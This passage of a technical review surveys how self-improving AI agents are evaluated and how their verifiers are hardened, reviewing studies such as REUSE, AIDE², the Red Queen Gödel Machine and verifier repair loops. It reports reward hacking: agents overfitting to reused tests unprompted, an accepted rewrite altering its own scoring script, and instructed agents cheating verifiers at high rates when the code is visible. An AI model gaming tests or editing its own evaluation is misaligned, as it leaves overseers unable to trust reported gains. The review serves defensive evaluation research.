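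These limits cover the worst case, and ordinary searches usually inflate scores less. Suppose a loop tests ten candidates on 200 cases and keeps the one with the highest score. If the candidates are no better than the incumbent and all have a true success rate of 50%, the winner's score will be about 5 percentage points too high on average.

The argument comes from adaptive data analysis, which studies what happens when earlier results from a dataset determine what an analyst asks of it next. Bertran and colleagues adapted their one-bit feedback from the Ladder, a method that Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed for competition leaderboards, and credit the general bound to Cynthia Dwork and colleagues (2015). *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) also cites earlier results by Hardt, Jonathan Ullman and Thomas Steinke, who showed that a determined analyst can extract enough information to ruin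 a reused test. It reports that frontier models searching for programs wrote this kind of overfitting into their code without being prompted to cheat.

Benchmarks have nevertheless held up better than the theory's worst case. Bertran and colleagues think this is because successful strategies are simple. They had one agent summarise another's strategy in at most 32 tokens, or about two dozen words, and gave the summary to a fresh agent that had never seen the test data. A summary that short can hold little detail specific to the test, yet the fresh agent came close to the original's performance at 38 of 41 checkpoints.

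But when Bertran and colleagues gave agents the actual test examples and told them to maximise the score by any means, the score on those examples was more than 10% better than on new data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Fresh agents could not reproduce these gains from short summaries, so having them try is a way to detect gains that do not carry over to new data.

#### Accounting for every possible history

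Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, criticise hidden audits like SEAL's for ignoring what the acceptance decisions themselves reveal. Their method, REUSE, also returns only the decision, but it demands stronger evidence as the number of possible histories grows. Suppose the agent proposes $K$ candidates per round and the loop has accepted $p$ changes before round $t$. The number of possible histories is

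$$\binom{t-1}{p}K^p,$$

because the acceptances could have happened in any $p$ of the earlier rounds, with any of $K$ candidates each time. REUSE divides the total allowed error, such as 5%, among all the comparisons that could arise in these histories. It applies a paired test with the resulting limit, so the 5% covers the whole run.

If each round tests one candidate and half of the allowed error is reserved for estimating the size of the gain, a first-round candidate needs at least 8 wins and no losses against the incumbent to be accepted. In round 11, after two acceptances, a candidate needs at least 22 wins and no losses. Small improvements therefore become impossible to confirm unless the test is large.

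Sun and colleagues tried REUSE on a task where a small language model improved a program for classifying forest land. Each run lasted 200 rounds and reused the same 2,000 test cases. The researchers counted an acceptance as false if the change did not improve the program's performance on 50,000 other examples.

| Acceptance rule | Changes accepted per run | False acceptances in 30 runs | Final gain in percentage points |
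|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best scorer | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Paired test, 5% error per candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Paired test, error split evenly over the run | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

Keeping the best scorer led to a false acceptance about one time in five, but the final program was as good as REUSE's. The false acceptances presumably did little harm here because most were small and later changes made up for them. REUSE is more valuable when the engineer needs to trust each change, for example when changes go straight to users. The even split also produced no false acceptances, so the experiment doesn't show that counting histories was necessary to prevent them. REUSE accepted more good changes than the even split because it allowed more error early in the run, when there were few possible histories.

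The alternative is to use new cases every time. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) freezes each candidate before collecting a fresh sample to judge it, which removes the dependence on earlier answers. Its guarantee doesn't hold if anyone inspects the same sample repeatedly. New cases are easy to generate for sorting, but an engineer improving a scaffold may have only a few hundred good tasks and will have to ration them.

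### Testing drafts before submitting them

The agent can also learn from tests during the search, before it asks for a verdict. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studied this with an optimizer model that edits the scaffold of an executor model, which repairs real software. In some runs the optimizer could also rewrite its own prompts, tools and notes.

The optimizer could read everything about 110 training tasks. After each round, it also received a summary of the results on 50 validation tasks. The summary listed which tasks its edit had fixed or broken but did not show their contents. Validation results determined which version to keep, and a separate set of 108 tasks measured the outcome. The table shows the results after six rounds, with one run for each set-up.

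| Can the optimizer edit itself? | Can it test drafts first? | Round selected | Test tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold, no search | – | – | 34.0% |
| No | No | 4 | 39.2% |
| Yes | No | 0 | 31.8% |
| No | Yes | 5 | 39.8% |
| Yes | Yes | 6 | 41.1% |

An optimizer that edited itself without testing drafts never beat the starting scaffold on the validation tasks, so the selection rule kept the starting scaffold. The 31.8% is therefore a second measurement of the starting scaffold, and its gap from the first, 34.0%, shows how much these results vary. Testing drafts seems to have made self-editing useful, since the combination reached 41.1%. But testing drafts added only 0.6 points when the optimizer couldn't edit itself, and the combination was less than two points ahead of ordinary search. One run per row isn't enough to tell whether differences that small are real.

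Wang, Ge and colleagues then built a fuller set of testing and diagnosis tools and added it to four existing search methods. With self-editing, the tools beat the original method in all 16 comparisons, by 0.6 to 10.3 points. Without self-editing, they fell behind in 8. For one of these methods, removing the ability to test drafts only lowered the result from 38.0% to 37.7%. That optimizer had stopped testing after the second round, when all nine of its tests had shown its drafts to be wrong.

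Its results were typical of the runs with the fuller tools, where only 17 of 170 draft tests showed that the draft fixed a task it was meant to fix. The edits that optimizers submitted fixed 148 validation tasks but broke 134, so looking only at the fixed tasks would have been very misleading. Optimizers that could edit themselves learned to include tasks that already worked, to see whether a draft broke them. They did this in 34 of 81 draft tests, compared with 2 of 89 for the other optimizers.

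Half of the changes in validation results disappeared on a second run. The more complete tools therefore count a task as fixed only if it passes twice. A task that passes by luck 30% of the time passes twice only 9% of the time.

The validation summary lists which of 50 tasks changed, which can reveal about 50 bits rather than one. After three rounds, the formula above therefore gives an error limit greater than 1, which guarantees nothing. The final percentages are believable because they come from separate test tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) follows the same practice on a smaller scale, with 48 programming tasks for choosing a scaffold and 100 others for reporting the result. Its method raised GPT-4o's average on those 100 from 81.2% to 87.0% over twelve runs.

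### Hidden grades in AIDE²

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao et al., 2026) describes AIDE², a Weco AI system that applies a hidden evaluation to an agent's own code. The agent improves programs for tasks such as training a machine-learning model, and sees a public score as it works. The runtime then tests the finished programs on private data, and the average result is the agent's grade. A second agent reads the grades of earlier versions and proposes the next rewrite of the first agent's code, which replaces the current version only if its grade is higher. Every version gets the same budget, so a rewrite cannot earn a higher grade by using a larger one.

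In an eight-day run, AIDE² accepted 7 of 99 rewrites, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. In two other runs, AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites.

The agent under test cannot see its grade, but the agent that proposes rewrites sees every grade as a number and could gradually tune its proposals to the private data. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested versions from the run on four benchmarks that the run had not used. The final version matched or beat the human-designed agent on all four, which is good evidence of real improvement. On two of them, an earlier version from step 47 did better than the final one, so the changes accepted after that step did not improve results on every benchmark.

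The final version also seemed less prone to reward hacking. On tasks that ask for faster GPU kernels, the measured speed-up failed to carry over to real use in 32% of cases, down from 55%. The rate for the human-designed agent was 39%, but with only 38 cases, the difference between the two agents is about three cases.

One accepted rewrite changed the evaluation itself by adding a patch that stopped a task's private scoring script from crashing whenever a single test case failed. The repair was sensible, but it shows that the agent's code could affect how the agent was graded, which proper isolation would prevent. Some of the rise in the grade may also have come from the patch.

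Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that the acceptance rule is vulnerable to luck. If a poor rewrite gets a high grade by chance, later rewrites build on it and have to beat its inflated grade, so the loop may reject real improvements. Grading the current version again alongside each candidate, as SEAL does, would reduce this problem but roughly double the amount of evaluation.

Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether an improved agent was better at proposing rewrites. They ran the loop for 50 steps six times, three with the agent from step 47 proposing the rewrites and three with the human-designed agent. The final grades averaged 0.780 with the step-47 agent and 0.782 with the human-designed one. Three runs each are too few to show which is better, and more runs would be very expensive.

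## Replacing the verifier as the agent improves

Suppose an agent has been rewriting sorting routines for a month, and every new candidate now passes the property test. The engineer needs a harder task if the routines are all correct, but a better test if some are wrong in ways the current one misses. Researchers disagree about how often to replace the verifier.

### Harder tasks or a new verifier

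One approach keeps the criterion fixed and changes only the difficulty of the tasks. This suits formal proof. The self-modifying Lean agent of Li, Wu and colleagues moved from warm-up lemmas to competition problems, and Lean checked both by the same rules. With a fixed criterion, a pass means the same thing throughout the search, and the engineer has to measure the verifier's errors only once.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to this approach, although it mostly argues for changing the evaluator. A model wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot, and the search scored them by how well the robot learned to walk. Some searches kept the original walking task, while others added a progressively larger obstacle. The researchers then tested the final agents on jumping, which the search had not used. All five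 searches with obstacles produced a robot that could jump, compared with three of the five without, but that difference could easily be chance. The criterion also wasn't quite fixed, because the obstacle tasks gave less weight to speed and more to holding a straight course.

*The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen team, argues the opposite, that no fixed reward stays effective as an agent grows stronger. Any test or judge is only a proxy for what people want, and it starts out incomplete because people often can't state their wishes in full until they see a result that violates them. Training then rewards the agent for satisfying the proxy, even where it differs from what they want. On this view, the verifier has to change along with the agent.

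The team's training curves support part of this. Without a monitor for suspicious shortcuts, the model's pass rate on software tasks could stay high while the share of passes that used no shortcut fell sharply late in training. The unchanged tests had become a worse guide to the model's ability. Results were much better with the monitor, but the team compared the updated monitor only with no monitor, so the results don't show that updating it was necessary. A monitor left unchanged from the start might have done nearly as well.

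How far the argument applies depends on the task. The claim about fixed rewards is too broad, because a complete specification with a sound proof checker leaves no gap for a stronger agent to exploit. For sorting, the Ordered and SameItems conditions will still be right when the agent is ten times better, but the property test only samples what they require, so it may need new inputs. For the clearer settings page, even the specification may change as users notice what they dislike. Even with the fixed approach, harder tasks need new specifications, which people can get wrong.

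A newer verifier isn't always better. The Qwen team found that its longest instructions made its repository reviewer worse. The version the team adopted picked the best of several projects more often than its predecessor did, but on average its picks fell slightly further short of the best available test score. An engineer therefore has to decide how to measure improvement before comparing two verifiers.

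### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine changes its evaluator

Iacob and colleagues' system combines periods of stability with planned changes. It is named after a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. Each version in the archive is a workspace that contains a coder, a code reviewer, and a meta-agent that edits all three. The meta-agent may not edit the software that runs the search and records the scores.

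The search alternates between making new versions and testing existing ones. On coding tasks, a coder receives two results, one for whether its patch passes the benchmark's tests and one for whether the current reviewer accepts the patch. The reviewer is a language model that reads the task and the patch but not the tests. It stays frozen throughout a period the paper calls an epoch, so all coders in that epoch have the same reviewer.

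Meanwhile, the search produces new reviewers as well. The system tests these challengers on patches already labelled right or wrong, a set the paper calls the anchor. At the end of the epoch it ranks the reviewers by a cautious estimate of their accuracy,

$$\text{5th percentile of } \mathrm{Beta}(1 + S_e,\; 1 + F_e),$$

where $S_e$ and $F_e$ count the labelled examples that reviewer $e$ judged correctly and incorrectly. A reviewer that is right on 8 examples out of 10 gets about 0.53, while one that is right on 75 out of 100 gets about 0.67. A challenger therefore can't win through a short run of luck. If it ties with the current reviewer, the current one stays.

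This rule limits how much damage a replacement can do. If every reviewer's estimate is within $\eta$ of its true accuracy $Q$ on the labelled set, then

$$Q(e_{\text{new}}) \ge Q(e_{\text{old}}) - 2\eta.$$

If accuracy estimates are off by at most 3 points, a new reviewer could be up to 6 points worse than the old one, because the system may have overrated the new reviewer and underrated the old one. This bound applies only to accuracy on the labelled set.

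After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer. Suppose the old reviewer accepted 90% of patches and the new one accepts 40%. Without the deletion, a mediocre coder with many old verdicts would rank above a better coder that only the stricter reviewer had judged. The system keeps results from the benchmark's tests, since the reviewer did not affect them. When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores on a paper-writing task, the ranking of versions barely changed after a replacement.

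To save compute, the system re-scores an old version only when the search returns to it, and it reuses the saved patch. It also doubles the interval between possible replacements each time. With a budget of $B$ evaluations, even re-scoring every earlier record at every replacement would then take fewer than $2B$ extra reviews, while re-scoring them after every evaluation would take on the order of $B^2$.

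### Two tasks out of 28

Iacob and colleagues compared the system with a version of the Huxley-Gödel Machine whose evaluator never changes. Both searches on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, used GPT-6 Astra.

| Held-out tasks | Changing reviewer | Fixed evaluator | Difference in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, 28 tasks | 82.1% (23) | 75.0% (21) | 2 |
| Polyglot, 166 tasks | 71.7% (119) | 69.9% (116) | 3 |

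The counts in brackets follow from the percentages and test set sizes given in the paper. The 7.1-point difference on DeepSWE amounts to two tasks. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 14 points worse to 29 points better. A paired comparison can be more precise, but even in the most favourable case, where the new coder solved everything the other did plus two more tasks, two equally good coders would produce a result that favourable a quarter of the time. On Polyglot, the 95% interval runs from about 8 points worse to 12 points better.

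When Iacob and colleagues allowed more reasoning, the DeepSWE coder still led by two tasks at medium effort and one at high effort. But these are the same 28 tasks, and each method had only one search. On Polyglot, the changing reviewer also used 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer search tokens to reach its result. I think the coding results are compatible with a modest benefit or with none.

The reviewers' record is another reason for caution. The system replaced the DeepSWE reviewer 11 times, but only three times before the search generated the winning coder. Every reviewer before the last accepted at least 80% of the patches that failed the tests, so their verdicts carried almost no information. The last reviewer was much better at spotting failures, but it came too late to help create the winner, though it may have helped select it. Any real advantage may have come from something other than the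 reviewers' verdicts. For example, 83% of the accepted code changes affected parts shared by the coder and reviewer, so work on the reviewer could have improved the coder directly.

Even the final reviewer would make a poor acceptance gate. Of the 1,181 patches it judged during the search, about 75% passed the tests. The pass rate was only slightly higher among the patches it accepted, at about 83%, and it rejected 65% of the patches that passed.

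Part of this harshness may come from how the system chose reviewers. After a replacement, it collected patches that the old reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The reward combined three rates:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}p_+ + \tfrac{1}{4}p_- + \tfrac{1}{4}r_P.$$

Here $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the reviewer's accuracy on patches labelled right and wrong, respectively, and $r_P$ is the share of the collected patches it rejects. But a patch that the old reviewer accepted isn't necessarily wrong. About seven in eight of the patches that the first replacement reviewer accepted had passed the tests. If such patches entered the collection unfiltered, new reviewers were rewarded for rejecting good patches.

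The case for replacing the verifier is stronger where no test exists. In one experiment, agents wrote scientific papers and a model reviewed them. When the reviewer stayed fixed, it eventually accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, although humans had accepted only half of the papers in its labelled data. Its decisions could no longer distinguish one writer from another, which is the saturation the Qwen team describes.

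### The benchmark inside the evaluator

The Red Queen Gödel Machine needs labelled examples because if evaluators and agents judged only each other, their standards could drift in any direction. A lenient reviewer would make every coder look good, and nothing would penalize the reviewer for it. The labels prevent this, but a fixed set of labelled examples with an average score is a benchmark, so the system now benchmarks the reviewer instead of the coder.

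It has the usual faults of benchmarks. On DeepSWE, the reviewers competed on 114 patches, two for each of 57 tasks. Three other models wrote the patches, and DeepSWE's own tests labelled them. *Veritas* found that some of those tests accept incomplete patches, so some patches labelled correct may be wrong. Results on the same patches also decided every replacement, which gives reviewers many chances to overfit to them.

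A reviewer can do well on the labelled patches but badly on patches from the search. The reviewer's score on the labelled set rose at each of the three replacements before the winning coder appeared, yet those reviewers still let nearly every failing patch through. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the labelled data limit what the evaluators can become. The evaluators can drift if the labels are weak, and good labels tie them to the judgements already in the data.

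An engineer can loosen this limit by adding labelled examples from the agent's recent work, provided somebody independently establishes the right answers. A slow but trusted routine can label any number of sorting outputs, but an engineer may need an hour to label each software repair.

### Repairing a verifier without changing the task

A verifier can also be improved without changing the task's instructions. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (October 2026), Zeng, Zhong and colleagues did this automatically for three collections of tasks. They used a weaker model to repair the verifiers, then measured how often stronger models could cheat them.

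The first change isolated the verifier by moving it to its own sandbox, which only a listed set of the agent's files could enter. The system built the list by running a known solution and recording which files that solution changed.

The repairs then ran in a loop of up to 15 rounds. One agent tried to pass the verifier without doing the task. It was a weaker model, but being able to read the verifier's code made up for this. When it succeeded, a second agent proposed a repair to the verifier, the list of permitted files or the agent's working environment. The next attack was run against the repaired version.

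The easiest way to stop cheating is to reject almost everything, so every repair had to meet three conditions before the system kept it:

- A reviewing model had to find that the repair did not weaken a real check or change what the task required.
- Every stored legitimate solution had to pass again.
- A fresh agent, which saw only the original instructions, had to solve the task and pass.

The fresh attempt exposed a problem that the stored solutions had not revealed. In an image-classification task, one repair passed all 11 stored solutions. The fresh agent then wrote a correct program that failed because it depended on a file missing from the new list. The system rejected the repair, and the next version added the file.

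The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, with three attempts per task. GPT-5.6-Luna, a weaker model, had made the repairs.

| Share of attempts that succeeded | Original verifier | After isolation | After the repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Deliberate cheating | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Deliberate cheating with the verifier's code visible | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

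The rates show that the repairs made cheating much harder with little harm to honest work. They don't measure how often an ordinary agent would cheat, because these agents were instructed to. The three protections for legitimate solutions mattered a great deal, since the rate for honest attempts fell to 71.2% when Zeng and colleagues removed them all.

Repeated repair also did better than a single repair based on many attacks. With the same protections and an agent that could read the verifier, 83.3% of attack attempts still succeeded after the single repair, compared with 63.1% after the full loop. Most of the loop's improvement came in the first two rounds, which cut the rate from 96.1% to 76.8%. The next 13 rounds brought it down to 63.1%. Zeng and colleagues could account for model calls costing about \$1.45 per task.

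The repaired verifiers are still far from safe against an agent that can read them. Opus 5 cheated successfully at least once in three attempts on 71.6% of the tasks. An engineer who uses this method should still keep the verifier's code secret. Results on the other two collections, SETA and KernelBench, were in the same direction.

| Claude Opus 5 | Honest attempts, before and after | Cheating, before and after | Cheating with code visible, before and after |
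|---|---|---|---|
| SETA, 155 tasks | 95.3% → 90.3% | 90.1% → 35.1% | 98.9% → 74.2% |
| KernelBench, 53 tasks | 98.7% → 98.1% | 93.1% → 0.0% | 98.1% → 81.1% |

The pass rate for honest attempts fell most on SETA, from 92.5% to 84.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the lost passes may have been wrong solutions that the old verifier had accepted, because an honest attempt counted as a success whenever the verifier passed it. Zeng and colleagues have not yet trained a model against the repaired verifiers, so it is not known whether the repairs will still work when an agent optimises against them for weeks.

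### Training the verifier and the generator in turn

Developers can train the model behind a verifier instead of replacing the verifier's code or instructions. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) did this for hard mathematics and science questions. A generator model writes a solution, and the verifier either accepts it or explains what is wrong so that the generator can try again. Both models started from Qwen3-8B, a small model by current standards.

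A verifier trained on known answers can learn whether a solution is wrong, but not where the reasoning failed. Wu and Raghunathan noticed that a model finds the error much more easily when it can compare the attempt with a correct solution. They let one copy of the verifier see the correct solution and trained another copy to give the same feedback without it, so the verifier needs correct solutions only during training.

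They then froze the verifier and trained the generator to improve its answers using the verifier's feedback. The two models train in turn, so the verifier stays fixed while the generator learns, as it does for the coders within one epoch of the Red Queen Gödel Machine. The generator's reward always depended on whether its last answer matched the known one, so the verifier could produce bad feedback but couldn't reward a wrong answer.

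| Questions | Before | After | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, hardest | 1.5% | 21.0% | Feedback from the trained verifier, same generator |
| Science, hard | 11.5% | 42.4% | Feedback from the trained verifier, same generator |
| Mathematics, hardest | 10.7% | 14.7% | Generator trained with feedback, then tested alone |
| Mathematics, hard | 36.7% | 47.7% | Generator trained with feedback, then tested alone |

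In science, an untrained verifier barely changed the scores, which shows how much good feedback can help. In mathematics, the generator improved even on its first attempt, before it received any feedback. Longer ordinary training did not improve its first attempts.

The better verifier explains only a small part of that last gain. Averaged over both groups of mathematics questions, the generator's first attempts were right 23.7% of the time before the extra training and 31.2% after it. A generator that trained on its own untrained feedback reached 29.8%, so most of the gain came from practice at revising answers. The trained verifier helped more when the generator could use feedback during the test, raising the final result from 39.4% to 43.3%.

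Wu and Raghunathan trained each model for only one round. They suggest that a better generator could supply harder mistakes for the next verifier to learn from, but they did not test this, and they leave open whether the method works for code. The method should transfer most easily to programming tasks that already have a correct solution and a reliable test, but these tasks least need a trained verifier.

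### A procedure for changing the verifier

The engineer should decide in advance what would make her consider replacing the verifier. Otherwise she may be tempted to replace it whenever progress stalls, and a more lenient verifier will always make the agent appear to improve.

| What she notices | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| A review finds that an accepted candidate is wrong | The verifier misses something | The verifier |
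| A review finds that correct candidates failed | The verifier is too strict | The verifier |
| The pass rate rises but reviewed samples get no better | The agent is fitting its work to the verifier | The verifier, once the gap is known |
| Nearly everything passes, and reviews confirm it is right | The tasks are too easy | The tasks, or the quantity being measured |
| Users want something the specification leaves out | The specification is incomplete | The specification, then the verifier |
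| A new model replaces the one behind the agent | The old error rates may no longer apply | Nothing until she has measured the rates again |

Suppose a review finds that an accepted sorting routine crashes on an empty list, which the property test never tried. She can then make the change in these steps:

1. **Pause between rounds.** She lets the current comparison finish, or discards it. Two candidates that faced different verifiers can't be compared.
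2. **Turn the failure into a regression test.** The crashing routine joins her collection of known candidates, with the label "wrong". It stays there permanently, so that a later repair can't quietly bring the gap back.
3. **Run the old and new verifiers on the whole collection.** The new one must reject the crashing routine and every wrong candidate that the old one caught. It must also accept all the correct routines. She should add at least one correct routine written after the repair, as Zeng and colleagues did with their fresh attempts.
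4. **Get approval from someone other than the agent.** The agent may report a gap or even draft the repair, but it must not install one. A colleague should read the change and pay most attention to any check that it removes or loosens. A second model can help, though it may share the agent's mistakes.
5. **Install the new verifier in the trusted runtime.** The log should record its hash, the reason for the change and who approved it.
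6. **Re-score the incumbent before testing anything new.** If it fails, the engineer goes back to the most recent accepted version that passes.

For a model-based reviewer, step 3 can't require a perfect score, because even a good replacement will get some examples wrong. She should choose the measure and the required margin beforehand, and keep the old reviewer if the result is a tie. Whoever writes the repair should not see all of the labelled examples, for the same reason that a scaffold needs held-out tasks.

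The remaining work is to re-score old candidates. Verdicts from the old property test should stay in the log but no longer count in any ranking. Running times remain valid as long as the timing code and the test lists haven't changed. The new test takes seconds, so she can run it on every saved routine. With a scaffold, where one evaluation may cost hundreds of dollars, it makes more sense to re-score the incumbent first and then only the versions the search returns to. If the agent's earlier outputs were saved, the new verifier can judge them without running the agent again.

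If the old verifier was too strict, the engineer should recheck the candidates it rejected. A verifier that compared outputs exactly might have rejected a fast routine because it swapped two customers called Smith, even though either order was acceptable. The agent may have learned to avoid that whole approach, so the engineer should also correct any of the agent's notes that record the rejection as a failure.

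## What an accepted change can still get wrong

Suppose the engineer's verifier makes no mistakes, and the agent can neither change it nor learn its hidden inputs. Every accepted change then meets the specification, but a change can still be wrong if the specification is wrong, and it can damage qualities the specification leaves out.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, give the example of a program that searches a sorted list. It receives a list $a$ of $n$ numbers and a number $k$, and must return the leftmost position of $k$, counting from zero, or −1 if $k$ is absent. Someone might write the condition on the output $p$ as

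$$(p=-1 \text{ and } a_i \ne k \text{ for every } i)\quad\text{or}\quad(0 \le p < n \text{ and } a_p = k).$$

Suppose a program should return the leftmost position of $k$ in a sorted list, but the formal condition accepts any position that holds $k$. If the list is 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and $k$ is 20, the right answer is 1, counting from 0, but the condition also allows 2 and 3. An ordinary binary search looks at the middle position first, finds 20 and returns 2. An agent can prove that this program meets the condition for every sorted list, and a proof checker will rightly accept the proof. If the list holds the customer numbers in an order book, and another program reads a customer's orders from the returned position onwards, it will miss customer 20's first order.

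Adding the condition that $a_i \ne k$ for every $i < p$ fixes this mistake. Agarwal and colleagues describe three other mistakes in the same specification, and each has a different effect on what a proof checker accepts.

| Mistake | Effect |
|---|---|
| The output may be any position of $k$ | A search that returns the wrong position passes |
| The input list may not contain repeats | The same search passes, because the proof doesn't cover lists with repeats |
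| The input list may be unsorted | Fast searches fail, and only a program that may read the whole list can pass |
| The output may not be −1 | Every program fails, because no output is right when $k$ is absent |

The ban on repeats restricts the inputs, so the proof covers fewer lists and the program has to do less. This is easy to overlook because the ban looks like extra strictness.

A larger example is zlib, a widely used compression library. According to Lean (2026), a general-purpose AI converted zlib to Lean, got the new version to pass the library's test suite, and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data. That is a strong result, but a program that stored every file without compressing it could satisfy the same theorem. The theorem also covers only files the program compressed itself, while a decompressor in daily use receives files from unknown sources.

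*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, which means running it on large numbers of generated inputs. This exposed two faults, neither of which contradicted the proofs. One was a denial-of-service vulnerability in code that no specification covered, and the other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, which the proofs assume is correct. Fuzzing takes little work compared with writing proofs, so it makes sense to do both for code that handles untrusted files.

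### Testing the specification

Verifying a program against a specification doesn't test whether the specification is right. *Spec-Harness* (2026) shows this with a function that swaps the case of a letter and returns other characters unchanged. A model's specification required only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so turning "b" into "Q" would satisfy it. The verifier accepted this specification, and it would also have accepted an empty one.

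*AlphaVerus* (2024) dealt with this problem early. It describes a loop that translates programs into Verus and uses the successful translations as examples for the next round. A group of models discards translations with flawed specifications before they are reused. Without this filter, programs with almost empty specifications would verify easily, and the model would learn to write more of them.

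By 2026, researchers were testing specifications by running them, as with VeriContest. Agarwal and colleagues collected 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and asked agents to write specifications for Verus. They turned each specification into a program and ran it on valid inputs, invalid inputs, right outputs and wrong outputs. Some of these cases came from the site's "hacks", inputs that competitors devised to break each other's solutions.

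Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every case for 77.8% of the problems. Other leading models did so for 51.1% to 57.8%, and open models for 21.5% to 25.5%. Models often failed to specify problems for which they could write correct code. The 77.8% figure may be too high, because measured success rates fell as the researchers added more varied cases. The hacks also exposed mistakes that the official tests missed. A model judge that assessed the specifications without running them missed 26% of the failures.

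Another method uses the proof checker itself. In Dafny, code that calls a function can rely only on the function's specification, not on how it works. The engineer can write a test stating that the search for 20 returns 1 and ask Dafny to prove it. Dafny can't prove this from the faulty condition above, because 1, 2 and 3 all satisfy that condition. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports that such tests exposed weak output conditions in programs that had already verified. The method also adds statements that should fail, to help catch specifications that are too permissive about inputs or too strict about outputs. The method solved 108 of 110 programs when it combined several models, though a comparison with manual solutions still found a few differences, such as a missing requirement that an array not be empty.

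Mutation testing also works on specifications, because a good one should reject a deliberately broken program. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) used it on conditions that models had inserted into code. Those from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 0.63 for holding on correct runs but only 0.26 for rejecting the broken programs. One typical condition required a list to have at least zero elements, which is always true. But the method can give false credit. In *Spec-Harness*, an empty specification scored 0.09 because the verifier couldn't prove an unrelated range check in one broken program.

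Whoever writes the specification should probably not see the candidate's code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (October 2026) gave models the requirements and an implementation. When the implementation was wrong, the models sometimes wrote specifications that matched the faulty code or were too weak to expose the error. Better prompts did not fully solve the problem.

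The main drawback is that this takes people's time. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) identifies the effort of writing specifications as a basic constraint on the use of formal verification. Testing them adds to that effort, because somebody has to supply inputs, right answers and plausible wrong answers. For the search function this takes minutes, and the list with three 20s is enough to expose the missing word. For a payment system, it may take someone who knows the business several days.

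### What Rice's theorem rules out

The Qwen team cited Rice's theorem (1953) as a reason no verifier can be perfect. The search function is an example of why the theorem applies even when the specification is perfect.

No procedure can always determine whether a program performs a leftmost search correctly. For any program $M$, we can build a new program that runs $M$, ignores its result, and then performs a correct leftmost search. The new program is correct if $M$ stops and incorrect if $M$ runs forever, because it then never returns an answer. A procedure that could always determine whether the new program is correct could therefore determine whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

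The theorem therefore rules out a verifier that handles all programs, always finishes, and makes no false acceptances or false rejections. A verifier that lacks one of these properties can still be useful.

A proof checker excludes some correct programs, including some for which no proof exists in its system. This is rarely a serious obstacle, because the agent can usually write a different program that is easier to prove correct. Some verifiers handle only a restricted class of programs. Lu's circuits, for example, have no loops and a fixed number of inputs, so checking every possible input shows whether a circuit is correct.

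The engineer can limit the inputs instead. There are 34 sorted lists of one to four integers from 1 to 3. Searching each list for every $k$ from 0 to 4 makes 170 cases, and a time limit on each run ensures that the test finishes. The test would catch the binary search that returns any match, but it could miss a fault that appears only in very long lists.

Rice's theorem also applies only to what a program computes. A verifier can always decide whether the code contains a banned command, or whether it returns the right answer for one given list within ten seconds, so the theorem is a weaker objection to verifiers than it may seem. It also doesn't explain why specifications are wrong. A perfect verifier is impossible, but even one would have accepted the search that skipped an order, because it would have checked the program against the same faulty condition.

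### Code that gets harder to change

Many things programmers care about never appear in a specification. An agent could make the sorting routine pass by adding a special case for each list that failed. After twenty such edits, the routine might still be correct, but it would be hard to change.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents' code changes as they keep extending it. The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 stages. At each stage, the agent receives a new description and its own code from the previous stage, but not the earlier conversation or the tests. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. It then adds support for two more languages, searching by code structure, automatic fixes, and finally support for three more languages. If the agent scatters rules for Python throughout the first version, it has to rewrite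 much of the tool later.

The researchers tracked two qualities. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions. Let $\text{CC}(f)$ be the cyclomatic complexity of function $f$, which is roughly the number of decisions it contains plus one. Then

$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f)\times\sqrt{\text{lines}(f)}, \qquad \text{erosion} = \frac{\sum_{\text{CC}(f)>10}\text{mass}(f)}{\sum_{f}\text{mass}(f)}.$$

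Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 20, and ten functions of 25 lines, each with a complexity of 2. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 10 each, so erosion is 200/300, or 0.67. This is about the average for the agents' code.

| | Agents | 473 open-source Python repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
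| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

Across all the problems, the average number of complicated functions rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages as the agent repeated nearly identical code for seven options.

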